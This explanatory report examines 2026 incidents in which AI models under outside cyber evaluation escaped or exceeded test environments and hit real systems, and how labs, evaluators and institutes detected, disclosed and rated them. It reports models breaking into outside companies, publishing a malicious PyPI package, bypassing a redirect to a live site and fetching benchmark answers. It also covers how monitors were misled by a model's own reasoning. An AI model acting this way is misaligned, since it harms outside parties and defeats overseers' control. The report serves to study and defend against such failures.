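# How AI labs, outside evaluators and government AI institutes report and respond to incidents during model evaluations

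## Who takes part in an outside evaluation, and what counts as an incident

An outside evaluation is a test of an AI model in which somebody other than the model's developer runs the test or supplies its environment. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use these tests to learn what a model can do, often before they release it. Many of the tests measure hacking ability, such as whether the model can break into a network or exploit a software flaw. Testers usually switch off some of the filters that ship with the public version, because a filter that refuses the task would hide what the model can do. In 2026, models in several such tests attacked computers belonging to people who had no part in the exercise, and labs, governments and victims learned of the attacks at very different times.

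### The 2026 cases

Most of the public argument is about a few events, many of which appear in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

- In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets.
- Anthropic's Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents, the earliest in January, all in test environments from the Israeli security firm Irregular.
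- An OpenAI model exploited a real website in an Irregular test, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August.
- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during an Irregular test and hacked another company.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, again in an Irregular test.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 4 August that AI agents, meaning models that work through many steps on their own, had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests.
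- Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fetched the answers to a benchmark from the code-sharing site GitHub during a test by the US firm Frontier Security, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.
- In October, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, as Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* recounts.

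People often mention a ninth case with these, in which an OpenAI model entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the model was in training at the time. The case therefore doesn't count as an outside evaluation incident, though it raises similar questions about who should have been told and when.

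Nobody has a full count of incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of "80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit and covers only one company.

### The five parties

The lab knows which version of the model is under test, which safeguards are off, and how the model behaved before. Where the lab runs the test in somebody else's environment, it also holds the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, but it may not have read them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs, begun on 23 July after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, that found break-ins dating back to April. A lab can also stop more than anyone else can. Anthropic halted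 all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began, and a lab can withdraw a model from a tester.

The evaluator knows the environment's boundary and what the instructions allowed. It should also know which machines can reach the internet, though Irregular and Anthropic both missed an open route. It can end a run and isolate the machines, but it sees less of the model. AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which it received through the labs' interfaces. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites AISI's own warning that such summaries may be less faithful than the original reasoning.

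In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company as "embedded assessors" who examine its models and safety work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Even embedded assessors therefore learn of incidents largely through the access the lab gives them.

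A government AI institute is a public body that tests and studies advanced AI, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When it runs a test, it can stop it, as any evaluator can, but it usually can't order a company to do anything. A lab that reports an incident to such an institute may therefore have informed part of the government without informing anyone who can compel it to act.

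A regulator or a public enforcer, such as an attorney general, can act against a company and change how it runs its next test. Neither controls the current test, and both may learn of an incident late. Public enforcers apply general law rather than rules written for AI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit, for example, relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It came about four months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach.

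The affected party is the person or organisation outside the test whose systems, data or accounts the model touched. It may be the first of the five parties to know about an incident, or it may never find out. Hugging Face spotted its intruder before OpenAI had identified the models as its own. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. An affected party that does notice sees traffic but can't reliably tell whose model is behind it. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI watched the agents on its site and even set up a channel for them to write to its employees, but only Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The affected party can only defend itself, for example by blocking addresses, cancelling stolen passwords or refusing a suspicious piece of code.

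### Reduced safeguards, cyber ranges and flags

The filters are mostly classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block apparent misuse. Before release, a lab wants to know how dangerous the model would be without them, partly to work out how strong the filters need to be. "Reduced safeguards" can refer to different set-ups. In its July cases, Anthropic had removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training. Labs sometimes also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

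AISI also gave its agents access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* calls both choices common practice in frontier evaluations. They make the result more realistic, but they leave only the containment of the test environment and any restraint the model has to stop actions that the filters would normally block. Anthropic considers testing without the filters safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It later found that the cyber classifiers on one of its newer models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the July incidents, which suggests how much protection it had given up.

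In computer security, a cyber range is a simulated network, built to resemble a real one, in which people or models can practise attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player has to break into a target machine, by whatever route works, and retrieve a piece of secret information called the flag. A test often combines the two. For example, AISI asked its agents to break into three connected simulated environments and bring back a final flag.

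Designers deliberately fill ranges with realistic detail, so a convincing company website doesn't prove to the model that it has left the exercise. The model also has instructions to attack its target. If the fictional target shares its name with a real company and the range is connected to the internet, following those instructions leads the model to attack the real company.

### Incident, near miss, and the passing on of news

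An evaluation incident is an event in which a model under test acts outside the authorised scope, or in which the test setup exposes outside people or systems to harm. Neither condition depends on the model's motives, though some labs do take motives into account. Google did not announce the Gemini break-ins until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, on the grounds that the episode was not an example of "misalignment", a model pursuing something other than what its makers intended. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), relaying The Verge's account, reports that Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and credited the model with stopping each time. That may well be a fair description of the model, but the break-ins still count as an incident because they affected three outside companies.

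A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it can also be an incident. In the AISI test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. This was an incident because the agent had left its authorised scope, and also a near miss because AISI found no resulting harm. Other bodies classify events differently. The OECD's incident monitor separates events where harm has occurred from those where it is only possible. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* counts the Irregular cases as events where harm has occurred, because unauthorised intrusion is itself a harm. (An AI system wrote that classification, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.) The statutes also have their own categories, which are "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident"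 in California's SB 53.

An organisation can report an incident in three ways. Escalation means telling someone with more authority to act, inside the organisation or outside it. Notification means telling a specified party, such as the lab or the victim. Disclosure means making the incident public. AISI did all three within about a week. It declared a security incident on the morning of the alert, told OpenAI on 3 August and GitHub before publication, and published on 4 August. An organisation can do any one of these without the others, and a company that says it "reported" an incident may mean any of the three.

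### Four kinds of event

Lowenstein Sandler warned in August that treating the summer's cases as one recurring failure would lead companies to fix the wrong thing, and ComplexDiscovery took much the same view. It is more useful to ask what the test's boundary was and how the model got outside it.

In a misconfigured environment, the people running the test wrongly believe the boundary is closed. This happened in the Irregular cases. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online, and no model had to break through a barrier to get online.

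A model can also act out of scope without getting past a technical barrier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. They had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had spelled out what they could and could not do online.

When most people hear that an AI "escaped", they picture a breakout from a sealed environment. OpenAI's test environment gave its models no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the environment, and used it to reach a machine that was online. From there, they reached Hugging Face.

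The remaining kind is a dangerous result with no outside effect. After its incidents, Anthropic rebuilt parts of them as simulations and ran its models again. In a replica of a capture-the-flag task, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Evaluations exist to produce findings like this, and there was no victim to notify. Whether anyone outside the lab should hear of such a finding quickly is a separate question from who must be told about a break-in.

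Some cases are hard to classify under this scheme. Kimi K3 reached GitHub because a list of permitted sites, meant for software maintenance, was too broad. It cheated on its test, but the published account reports no harm to anyone. The Epoch AI case changed category partway through. The agents began on the live site. After the two organisations moved the test to a local copy, some agents worked out the live site's address and connected to it directly, bypassing Trajectory Labs' redirection.

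Readers also can't infer much about how well the model behaved from the kind of event. In July Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. After a longer study, it withdrew its stronger claims about what Claude believed, and concluded that the models had read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on and had been reckless. The environment had still been misconfigured, but a report that covered only the misconfiguration would have missed the problems with the models' behaviour.

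### When the clock starts

A reporting clock is the time allowed for a report, counted from a defined event. The clock could plausibly start when the model acts (occurrence), when a person or system notices (detection), when staff establish that the incident is real (confirmation), or when the party with the duty to report learns of it (awareness).

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is testing a lab's model, and the lab must report any incident to an authority within five days. The lab files its report at noon on Wednesday 10 June.

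| The clock starts at | Date and time | Time until the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model logs in to an outside company's server | Monday 1 June, 02:00 | 9 days 10 hours | Late |
| Detection: the evaluator's monitoring raises an alert | Wednesday 3 June, 10:00 | 7 days 2 hours | Late |
| Confirmation: the evaluator's staff establish that the server is real | Friday 5 June, 16:00 | 4 days 20 hours | On time |
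| Awareness: the lab receives the evaluator's message | Monday 8 June, 09:00 | 2 days 3 hours | On time |

The real cases have gaps of this sort. In the AISI test, the out-of-scope activity began on 25 July and AISI caught it on 28 July. OpenAI learned that its model was involved six days later, on 3 August, and a public statement followed the next day.

Each starting point for a reporting deadline has a drawback. A deadline that runs from occurrence can expire before anybody knows there is something to report. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, happened in January, and the company found it in August. Starting at confirmation is fairer to the investigator, but confirmation can take very long when there are many cases, and an organisation whose deadline hasn't started has little reason to hurry. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that OpenAI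 expects the work of verifying its agents' activity and notifying third parties to last months. Starting at detection requires a rule about whose detection counts, since Hugging Face saw the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. Starting when the lab becomes aware avoids blaming the lab for what an evaluator kept to itself, but the evaluator's own delay, almost five days from alert to message in the invented case, then breaks no deadline unless the evaluator has a separate one.

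## How an incident is detected, stopped and classified

Usually, a signal reaches a person, who reads what the model did, stops the test, declares an incident and later rates how serious it was. In July, AISI got from the alert to a full stop within an hour. Anthropic stopped on less evidence, halting its cyber evaluations once old transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three break-ins only the next day. Stopping before confirming an incident makes sense because a needless pause delays testing by only some days, while waiting can leave a stranger's data compromised.

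### How long anyone has to step in

Anthropic's four incidents lasted long enough for somebody to intervene. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action, but it didn't publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, until about its 1,400th. A person checking every couple of hours would probably have caught it. There was much less time to stop Claude Opus 4.7. It spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name, and about 25 actions later it was downloading the email addresses of that company's users. At the pace of these runs, 25 actions take less than half an hour, so only an automatic block was likely to prevent the download.

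No person stopped any of the runs whose endings Anthropic describes. One ended because the session timed out, one because the target's server stopped responding, one because the model concluded that its target was real, and one because the model had used up its budget. The model that used up its budget, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to abort much sooner, after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to end the run seven more times, and nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time.

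Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July, the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works for common faults but can easily miss faults as rare as these. The July search found six bad runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500. A review of a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

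Similarly, nobody realised what OpenAI's agents were doing during the two months they spent hacking through various systems before they reached Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

### What live and offline monitors catch

Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though those same incidents prompted the company to build the monitors.

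The company also tried three monitors designed for other purposes on the transcripts of its first three incidents. These were the cyber classifiers from its public models, an auto-mode classifier that stops Claude's coding product from taking dangerous actions on its own, and an offline monitor that checks transcripts afterward, mainly for sabotage.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
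|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, thanks to the model's own remarks about harm |

The cyber classifiers are unsuitable for monitoring these tests, even though they look best in this comparison. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript, while still processing the instructions, because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. They would have ended a contained test just as quickly. Permitted and forbidden actions in a hacking test can look identical except for their target, so a useful monitor needs information about which targets are in scope.

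The offline monitor has a different weakness, which is that the reasoning it reads can mislead it. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The evaluator METR had the same problem when it used AI models to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous".

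The internal research model's case suggests that monitors should not ignore a model's reasoning, because the monitor raised a flag only after the model had noticed the harm and written about it. According to Anthropic's figures, running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents.

Reviewers also have to take an alert seriously for it to be useful. Anthropic uses automated checks to find flawed tasks in its training. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

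### What a search of old records can find

Anthropic's retrospective searches are the best public measurement of how well a lab can detect past incidents. The July search found three incidents. To save time, the company relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found the January incident in those transcripts in August, while compiling records to share with METR. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

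The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These came from its own red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and other internal logs. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

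Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, though four is a small number. A search that misses three in ten such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The four are also not a fair sample. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and an incident that an earlier search found is probably easier to find than one it missed.

There are several ways in which an incident could have slipped through:

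- The first stage would pass over a transcript with no visible trace of internet access, for instance because the log was incomplete. Claude never reviewed the other 472 million or so transcripts.
- The second stage asked one Claude model to judge another's account of itself, which is where the offline monitor failed on Mythos 5.
- A lab can search only the records it has. Anthropic's description of the search doesn't mention tests that outside evaluators ran on their own systems, and the attack on a public software project during AISI's test isn't among the four incidents.
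- "Similar or worse severity" leaves room for milder cases. In August Anthropic said that models in its internal evaluations had made use of various misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in outside.

The wide search is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's own records don't contain many more incidents like the four. It provides little evidence about minor incidents, or about tests whose records someone else holds.

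Evaluators have begun to search their own records too. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. That result calls for some caution, because Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four. AISI is also auditing its past tests.

Searching old records can't replace live monitoring, because it finds incidents only after the harm is done. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. However, a live monitor catches only what its designers thought to look for, while a lab can search old records again when it learns of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did in July.

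### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. By 9 September it was describing them as requirements that partners must meet before such a test. They apply wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own software, environments or agents. Testers should:

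- run each evaluation in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for holes in the sandbox beforehand, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out, under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution;
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access");
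- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, with a monitor that has been told the scope, alerts a person when a run goes outside it, and ends the exercise.

Tests run in isolation by default. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

Isolation probably matters most. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. A model told to look for a way out would quite likely have found the open route. No advance check that the task was solvable could have revealed the problem in the January incident, because the task became impossible partway through, when the model knocked its own target offline.

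Anthropic's experiments give mixed support to the rule about scope. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model accessed the real company's system about 69% of the time without a note from the operator prohibiting it, and never with one. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within scope made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. An instruction at the top of the prompt might have kept Mythos 5 from going out of scope in the first place, but the replays didn't test that. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and it would be rash to rely on such an instruction many hours later, which is a good reason to have something outside the model that can end the run.

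The August list doesn't specify whether the person who receives the alert should work for the tester or the lab, and it sets no deadline for telling the lab. A tester could follow every item on the list, end a run within seconds of a violation, and tell Anthropic a week later. Anthropic said it would keep refining the practices, but its September post refers readers back to the August text for the details.

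### Rating how serious it was

Labs can rate an incident by the harm it did or by how badly the model behaved, and the two ratings can differ. In July, Anthropic said that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact of the three it had found, because the model had got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, the company rated the behaviour in each transcript on a colour scale from red to green, which it described as subjective. Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows, which is milder than the two reds and an orange that Mythos 5 received. A single severity number would hide either the harm, which the affected company will care about, or the behaviour, which should matter more to somebody deciding whether to release the model.

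Most public scales measure harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), using a classification of harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* lists ten categories for the scale, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. It doesn't claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy and a 3 for financial loss are not comparable. The MIT Risk Repository describes a later version with 13 categories, in which a language model assigns the scores. The OECD's distinction between actual and potential harm doesn't grade severity.

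"Near miss" is a particularly loose label. METR applied it to two attacks by outsiders on its own systems, although in one the attackers stole an access key and used a substantial amount of its credits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the type of incident and how far a risk has materialised as separate design choices. Separating them would at least have made METR's label clearer.

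*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response. It has eight criteria, includes a five-level harm scale, and leads to one of three outcomes: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". The researchers tried it on ten incidents, but the PyPI case was not among them, so that case is a useful trial. The fourth criterion groups incidents with a common cause, so the later answers in the table treat Anthropic's four incidents together.

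| Criterion | Answer for the PyPI incident |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes |
| 2. Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control? | Probably not, but the last is arguable |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, misconfigured environments from the same supplier |
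| 5. Did harm reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? | There was harm, but below "severe" in the ordinary sense |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | No, PyPI removed the package itself |
| 7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | None reported |
| 8. Did a close call reveal a failure that affects others? | Yes, other labs used the same supplier |

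The result is an alert, but that rating depends heavily on the third criterion, loss of developer control, which triggers immediate escalation whether or not anyone has been harmed. Mythos 5 spent hours on the open internet without anybody at Anthropic knowing, which could reasonably be called a loss of control. But the model stuck to its assigned task and did not try to evade oversight, and Anthropic could have ended the run at any moment had it been watching. The framework seems to use the phrase narrowly, since it rates a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent as an alert. Two careful people could still rate the incident differently, and adding detail to the harm scale would not settle the disagreement.

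A weakness of the harm scale is that it has no way to add up scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues found that two of their cases, one about sexual deepfakes and one about psychological harm from chatbots, scored 3 in several categories without reaching 4 in any. A break-in that exposes private data, costs money and damages property, each to a moderate degree, could stay below the threshold in the same way.

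The rating also depends on when it is made. In July, Anthropic could only suspect that other labs had the same problem, and it encouraged them to check. By 18 September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all confirmed incidents in Irregular's tests, so the eighth criterion could then be answered with facts instead of a guess. A lab that rates an incident only once, on the day it finds it, can use only its own records.

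## How notice travelled between one evaluator and several labs

Anthropic could search only its own transcripts, but Irregular, the firm that built the faulty test environments, also had logs of other labs' tests. The firm, founded in 2023 and formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models before release against simulated companies and their networks. Its clients compete with one another. After Anthropic told it about the break-ins, Irregular had to find out which other clients had the same problem and decide what to tell them.

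### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own announcements. Meta's statement appears in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and Google's and Irregular's statements appear in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems | Nobody, as far as anyone has said |
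| April | Earliest of the three Claude incidents that Anthropic announced in July | Nobody, as far as anyone has said |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems | Nobody, as far as anyone has said |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and halts its cyber evaluations | Anthropic suspects a problem |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations | Irregular and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach |
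| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July, exact days not public | Irregular notifies Meta and Google | Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes | The public, about Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes | The public, about OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a press report | The public, about Meta |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account | |
| August, exact day not public | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
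| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident | The public, about a fourth Claude case |
| 18 September | Google confirms a press report | The public, about Google |

The first warning went from a lab to the evaluator, Irregular. Irregular said in September that it had told the relevant developers in late July, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, took this to mean all four labs. But in Anthropic's case, the lab told Irregular. By Anthropic's account, neither company knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's review found it.

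OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face had prompted that review. Eight days later, OpenAI learned from Irregular that its own models had been involved in a separate incident. Without the announcement, the Irregular cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Months before discovery, days after it

Some companies have given only the month of an event, so the next table shows the shortest and longest possible gaps. "Late July" here means 27 to 31 July, since Irregular heard from Anthropic on the 27th.

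| Case | From break-in to discovery | From discovery to the lab hearing of it | From the lab hearing of it to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest April incident | 85 to 114 days | None, the lab found it | 6 days |
| Anthropic, January incident | 182 to 242 days | None, the lab found it | 9 to 39 days |
| OpenAI | Not public | Up to 2 days | 6 days |
| Meta | Not public | Up to 4 days | 5 to 9 days |
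| Google | 57 to 91 days | Up to 4 days | 49 to 53 days |

In every case with a known date, the incident went unnoticed for longer than all the later steps took. Reading the transcripts soon after each test could have saved months, compared with the few days that quicker messages between the companies would have saved.

Three days, including a weekend, passed between Anthropic's discovery and its call to Irregular. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on the Thursday. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation only after working on the problem with a client, presumably Anthropic, so another lab's model could in principle have used the same open connection over that weekend. Nobody has said whether any lab was running tests then. It would still have been safer for Anthropic to warn Irregular on the Thursday, when it only suspected a problem, and a false alarm would have done little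 harm.

Google is the exception to the pattern of quick publication, taking about seven weeks and speaking only after a press report. One reason for its silence was its view that the episode wasn't misalignment. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, gives a second reason, that the models had done the three companies no damage. Google says that it made sure the companies knew and that it notified authorities, but it has not said which authorities or when. The seven weeks are therefore only the delay in telling the public.

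Meta also spoke after a reporter had the story. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's milder statement later that day acknowledged that the model had exploited a vulnerability and promised a full retrospective once Meta had the facts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have published without being prompted by a press report.

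### What Irregular told its other clients

Of the labs, OpenAI has given the most detailed account of the warning it received. According to OpenAI, Irregular reported on 29 July that a fictional target shared its name with a real domain and that an OpenAI model had exploited the real website. The model had also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment, but OpenAI has not said whether Irregular named those labs, or whether it mentioned the incidents in its first message.

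Much less is known about the other two warnings. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company learned of its incident from Irregular, but gave no date. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports that Irregular told Meta "immediately following the incident", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record because Irregular didn't know about the open connection until 27 July. An immediate warning would put Meta's incident in the last days of July, when Irregular was already dealing with the fault. The phrase is more likely a loose paraphrase of Stone's statement. For Google, the only available date is "late July", which came from Irregular.

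Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes an Irregular representative: "All relevant labs were notified in late July". It isn't public how Irregular decided which labs were "relevant", how many of its clients had models that stayed inside the simulation, or whether it told any of those clients that the environment had been faulty. These labs would want to know, at least so they could check their own transcripts.

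The public heard even less. On 30 July, Irregular told Axios that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). When a reporter asked a week later whether any other clients had the problem, a spokesperson refused to go into further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

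Refusing to answer was defensible, since Google may have had a right to expect confidentiality. What Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* is harder to defend. The company published the post on 14 August, a date that CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* helps to establish. In the opening summary, Irregular said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's case stayed secret for another 35 days. Further down, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that three labs were involved and that all three had commented publicly.

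### Warning one client without exposing another

Irregular was in an awkward position between 27 and 30 July because OpenAI needed a warning about an environment involved in incidents that Anthropic, its direct competitor, had not yet made public. Irregular knew from Anthropic that Claude models, including an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release, had broken into real companies. Irregular warned OpenAI on 29 July, a day before Anthropic's announcement.

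A useful warning to OpenAI had to identify the faulty scenario, the open connection and the approximate dates, so that its staff could find the right transcripts. It could leave out the competitor that had found the fault, the model being tested and the model's results. But so few companies build frontier models that a lab could often guess who else was involved. Even the date of a test can be commercially sensitive, because Irregular usually runs these evaluations shortly before a release, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. News that a competitor's model was in testing last week therefore suggests that a launch is near.

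According to Irregular, the real company affected lacked several common security practices and was easy for most frontier models to exploit. A lab needs the company's name to search its own records properly, but each additional lab that receives the name also learns of a weakly defended target, perhaps before the company has fixed anything.

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by splitting the warning in two. It could tell every client at once that a particular scenario had a fault, without mentioning anyone's results, and then tell each client privately what its own models did. The first message would reveal little confidential information and would also reach clients the evaluator wrongly believed were unaffected. Nobody has shown that Irregular did this, or that its agreements with the labs would have allowed it.

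Irregular could protect its clients in future tests without telling them anything about one another. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore access until it has a new process for containing them. But a client can't know whether its past tests need investigating unless the evaluator tells it which of its runs used the faulty set-up.

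SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary published in October, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a fault three months later could work out which clients' runs were exposed to it. That would require a record of the exact configuration behind each run. Irregular did similar tracing for OpenAI within two days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the January incident also took place in an environment from Irregular. Irregular says it reviewed all relevant logs after the July warning, but Anthropic, not Irregular, found the January case in August. Either Irregular's review didn't cover that test or it missed what the model had done.

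Irregular has conceded that the industry lacks good arrangements for these situations. In its August post, it asked for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as transcripts. It also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely but gave no publication date, and it does not appear to have published the paper since.

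Another difficulty is that the evaluator decides whom to warn about its own mistake, and each warning means admitting the mistake to a paying client. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that the main danger is that so much testing is concentrated in one small company. That seems right about shared faults, but the concentration also had an advantage. Because Irregular held logs for several labs, one report from Anthropic was enough to uncover cases at three others. If four separate evaluators had made the same mistake, Anthropic's report to one of them would not have helped the other three evaluators' clients.

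### One issue or many incidents

Irregular said in August that the labs' later announcements concerned the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. The instructions gave the target's name and its internal addresses within the simulation. Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website. In a few runs, usually after hundreds of turns, models from several labs targeted that website instead of the simulated company.

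There is a good case for treating the fault as one problem. Constantin points out that one misconfigured environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four labs independently losing control of four models would tell us something about what models can do. Someone who counted four unrelated escapes could easily conclude that every lab needed better barriers against its own models, when the urgent job was to close one connection at Irregular. The single scenario also fits much of what the labs have reported. OpenAI's model, Claude Opus 4.7 and, in one of its three break-ins, Gemini each attacked a site whose name matched the fictional target. Gemini got into the other two companies after searching the web for the target's name and finding other firms' credentials in public repositories.

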